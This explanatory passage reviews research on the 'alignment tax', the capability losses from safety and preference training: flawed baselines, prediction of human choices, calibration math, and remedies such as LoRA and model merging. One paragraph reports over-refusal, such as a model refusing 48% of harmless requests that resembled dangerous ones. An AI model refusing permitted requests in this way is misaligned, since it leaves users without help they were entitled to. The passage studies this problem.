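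A limit on length causes a related problem. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, less than half of what the original model in the table used on a typical AIME problem. Some of their scores also look odd. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 19.2% on MATH-500, although Alibaba, its developer, reported about 75% on the full MATH test. Either the limit or the way the scorer extracted answers probably lowered some models' scores by many points. The 39-point loss they found from short refusals may therefore be too high or too low, since a limit that cuts off the original model's long reasoning also makes the tax look smaller.

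Rescoring cannot fix an unmatched baseline. The investigator has to train a comparison model with the same compute, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did. Training each version several times also helps. The loss on sorting questions ranged from 17 to 45 points across Yuan's eight runs, which differed only in their random seeds, so a single run could have given a very misleading figure.

Chance can also hide a real tax, because a small experiment may have too little data to show a significant difference. Yuan instead used an equivalence test, counting an ability as preserved only if the whole 90% interval for the change lay within a preset margin of 5 points either way. Extraction passed, with a change of −0.6 points and an interval of −2.1 to 1.0. A test of calling software tools did not pass, because although the average loss was only 3.5 points, one of the two intervals Yuan calculated extended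 to −5.3.

### Losses that standard tests miss

Even a well-matched comparison covers only the abilities its designers chose to test. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether models can predict what people will do. The researchers compared 120 base models with aligned versions from the same developers, using 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated cooperation. They gave each model the history of a game, then correlated the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices with the choices people made.

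The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons (91%) when each model used its usual prompt format. Shapira and colleagues also compared the models using the same format. The base model still predicted better in 83% of comparisons when both used plain text and 84% when both used the chat format, so format explains only a little of the gap. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the aligned versions.

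The result reversed in simpler situations. Aligned models were better at predicting choices in games played only once, by about four to one, and choices between lotteries, by about two to one. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment training shifts a model toward behavior that people approve of. This shift helps prediction when people behave as textbooks say they should, but hurts it once they retaliate or bluff. The aligned models aren't worse at prediction in general, but a researcher who uses them to simulate negotiations will get simulated people who are too well behaved.

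Shapira and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which alignment training reduced the variety of models' outputs and worsened their calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The mathematics of preference training helps explain both. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Zhu and colleagues give the ideal result:

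new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to give two good answers, whose rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. With β at 0.1, the first becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. The model then gives the first answer 88% of the time, so a small difference in reward has removed most of the variety.

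Calibration can get worse in the same way. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and each is correct that often. If the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, the same formula raises A's share to 92%, although A is still correct only 60% of the time. Anyone who treats the model's probabilities as confidence will trust it too much. Its score on a standard benchmark may even improve, because the model gives its best guess more consistently.

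Most benchmarks test one question at a time, so they can also miss a decline in how well a model handles conversation. Zhu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B on preferences with an adapter, a small added layer whose influence they could turn up or down. When they quadrupled its influence, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 11.5% to 35.4%. Its MT-Bench score rose slightly for the first question in a conversation but fell from 7.5 to 5.6 out of 10 for the second. Ordinary DPO on the same model raised both MT-Bench scores, and the other three models showed no comparable drop, so the damage came from this particular combination of model and method.

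Needless refusals are perhaps the most practical drawback of alignment. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model kept its capability average within a point of the original's, but it refused 48% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, up from 5%. Training on examples of such requests lowered the figure to 22%. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, a small change for one user that a company with millions of users would notice.

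### When a tax appears and what removes it

The alignment tax is largest when a developer tunes every weight of a finished reasoning model on short, uniform refusals. In the two experiments that did this, reasoning accuracy fell by 31 and 39 points, though shorter reasoning and scoring problems may account for part of the drops. Less extreme methods lowered scores much less. Full preference tuning lowered them by 2 to 5 points in Kim and colleagues' models, and a common reinforcement learning method with a single reward for safe answers lowered them by 1 to 4 points in Sun and colleagues' comparisons.

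Limiting how much safety training can change a model removes most of the loss in reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models on the same kind of short refusals that Huang and colleagues used. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In its smallest form, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full tuning. The models became about as safe as with full tuning, and their accuracy in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the original.

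LoRA doesn't always work, however. It failed when Xue and Mirzasoleiman used it on a model whose instruction following they wanted to preserve. Their theory is that a small correction does more damage to a skill that depends on few directions in the model's weights. Yuan's model also lost 30 points in sorting questions, even though LoRA adjusted only 0.034% of its parameters. The preference data favored long answers, but the sorting task required a single label.

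Another remedy is to keep training on capability alongside safety. Sun and colleagues add a correction for cases where the two conflict. Let s be the change that safety training would make to the weights and r the change that reasoning training would make. If they point in partly opposite directions, so that s · r is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of s:

corrected s = s − (s · r / r · r) × r

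If the reasoning update is r = (1, 0) and the safety update is s = (−1, 2), the corrected safety update is (0, 2), which still improves safety but no longer undoes the reasoning update. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

Capability averages changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, while safety averages rose by roughly 30 to 50 points. Scores on individual tests varied more. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 56 of 166 problems on one coding test, down from 66, but made up for it on other tests. The correction seems to have helped only a little, since the model solved 54 of those problems without it.

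Developers can also use model merging, which averages a model's weights from before and after alignment training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Yong Lin and colleagues in which merging was the best of several remedies for losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, although a slight loss remained. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment data to the pretraining mix and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

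The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety tuning will "inevitably" cause. That is hard to reconcile with the equal-compute and LoRA results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss, which fits the evidence better.

Whether these results hold for the largest models is less certain. Most of the experiments used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Bai and colleagues' early results suggest that small models lose more capability. When Sun and colleagues trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while the share of its reasoning that judges considered safe rose from 38% to 73%.
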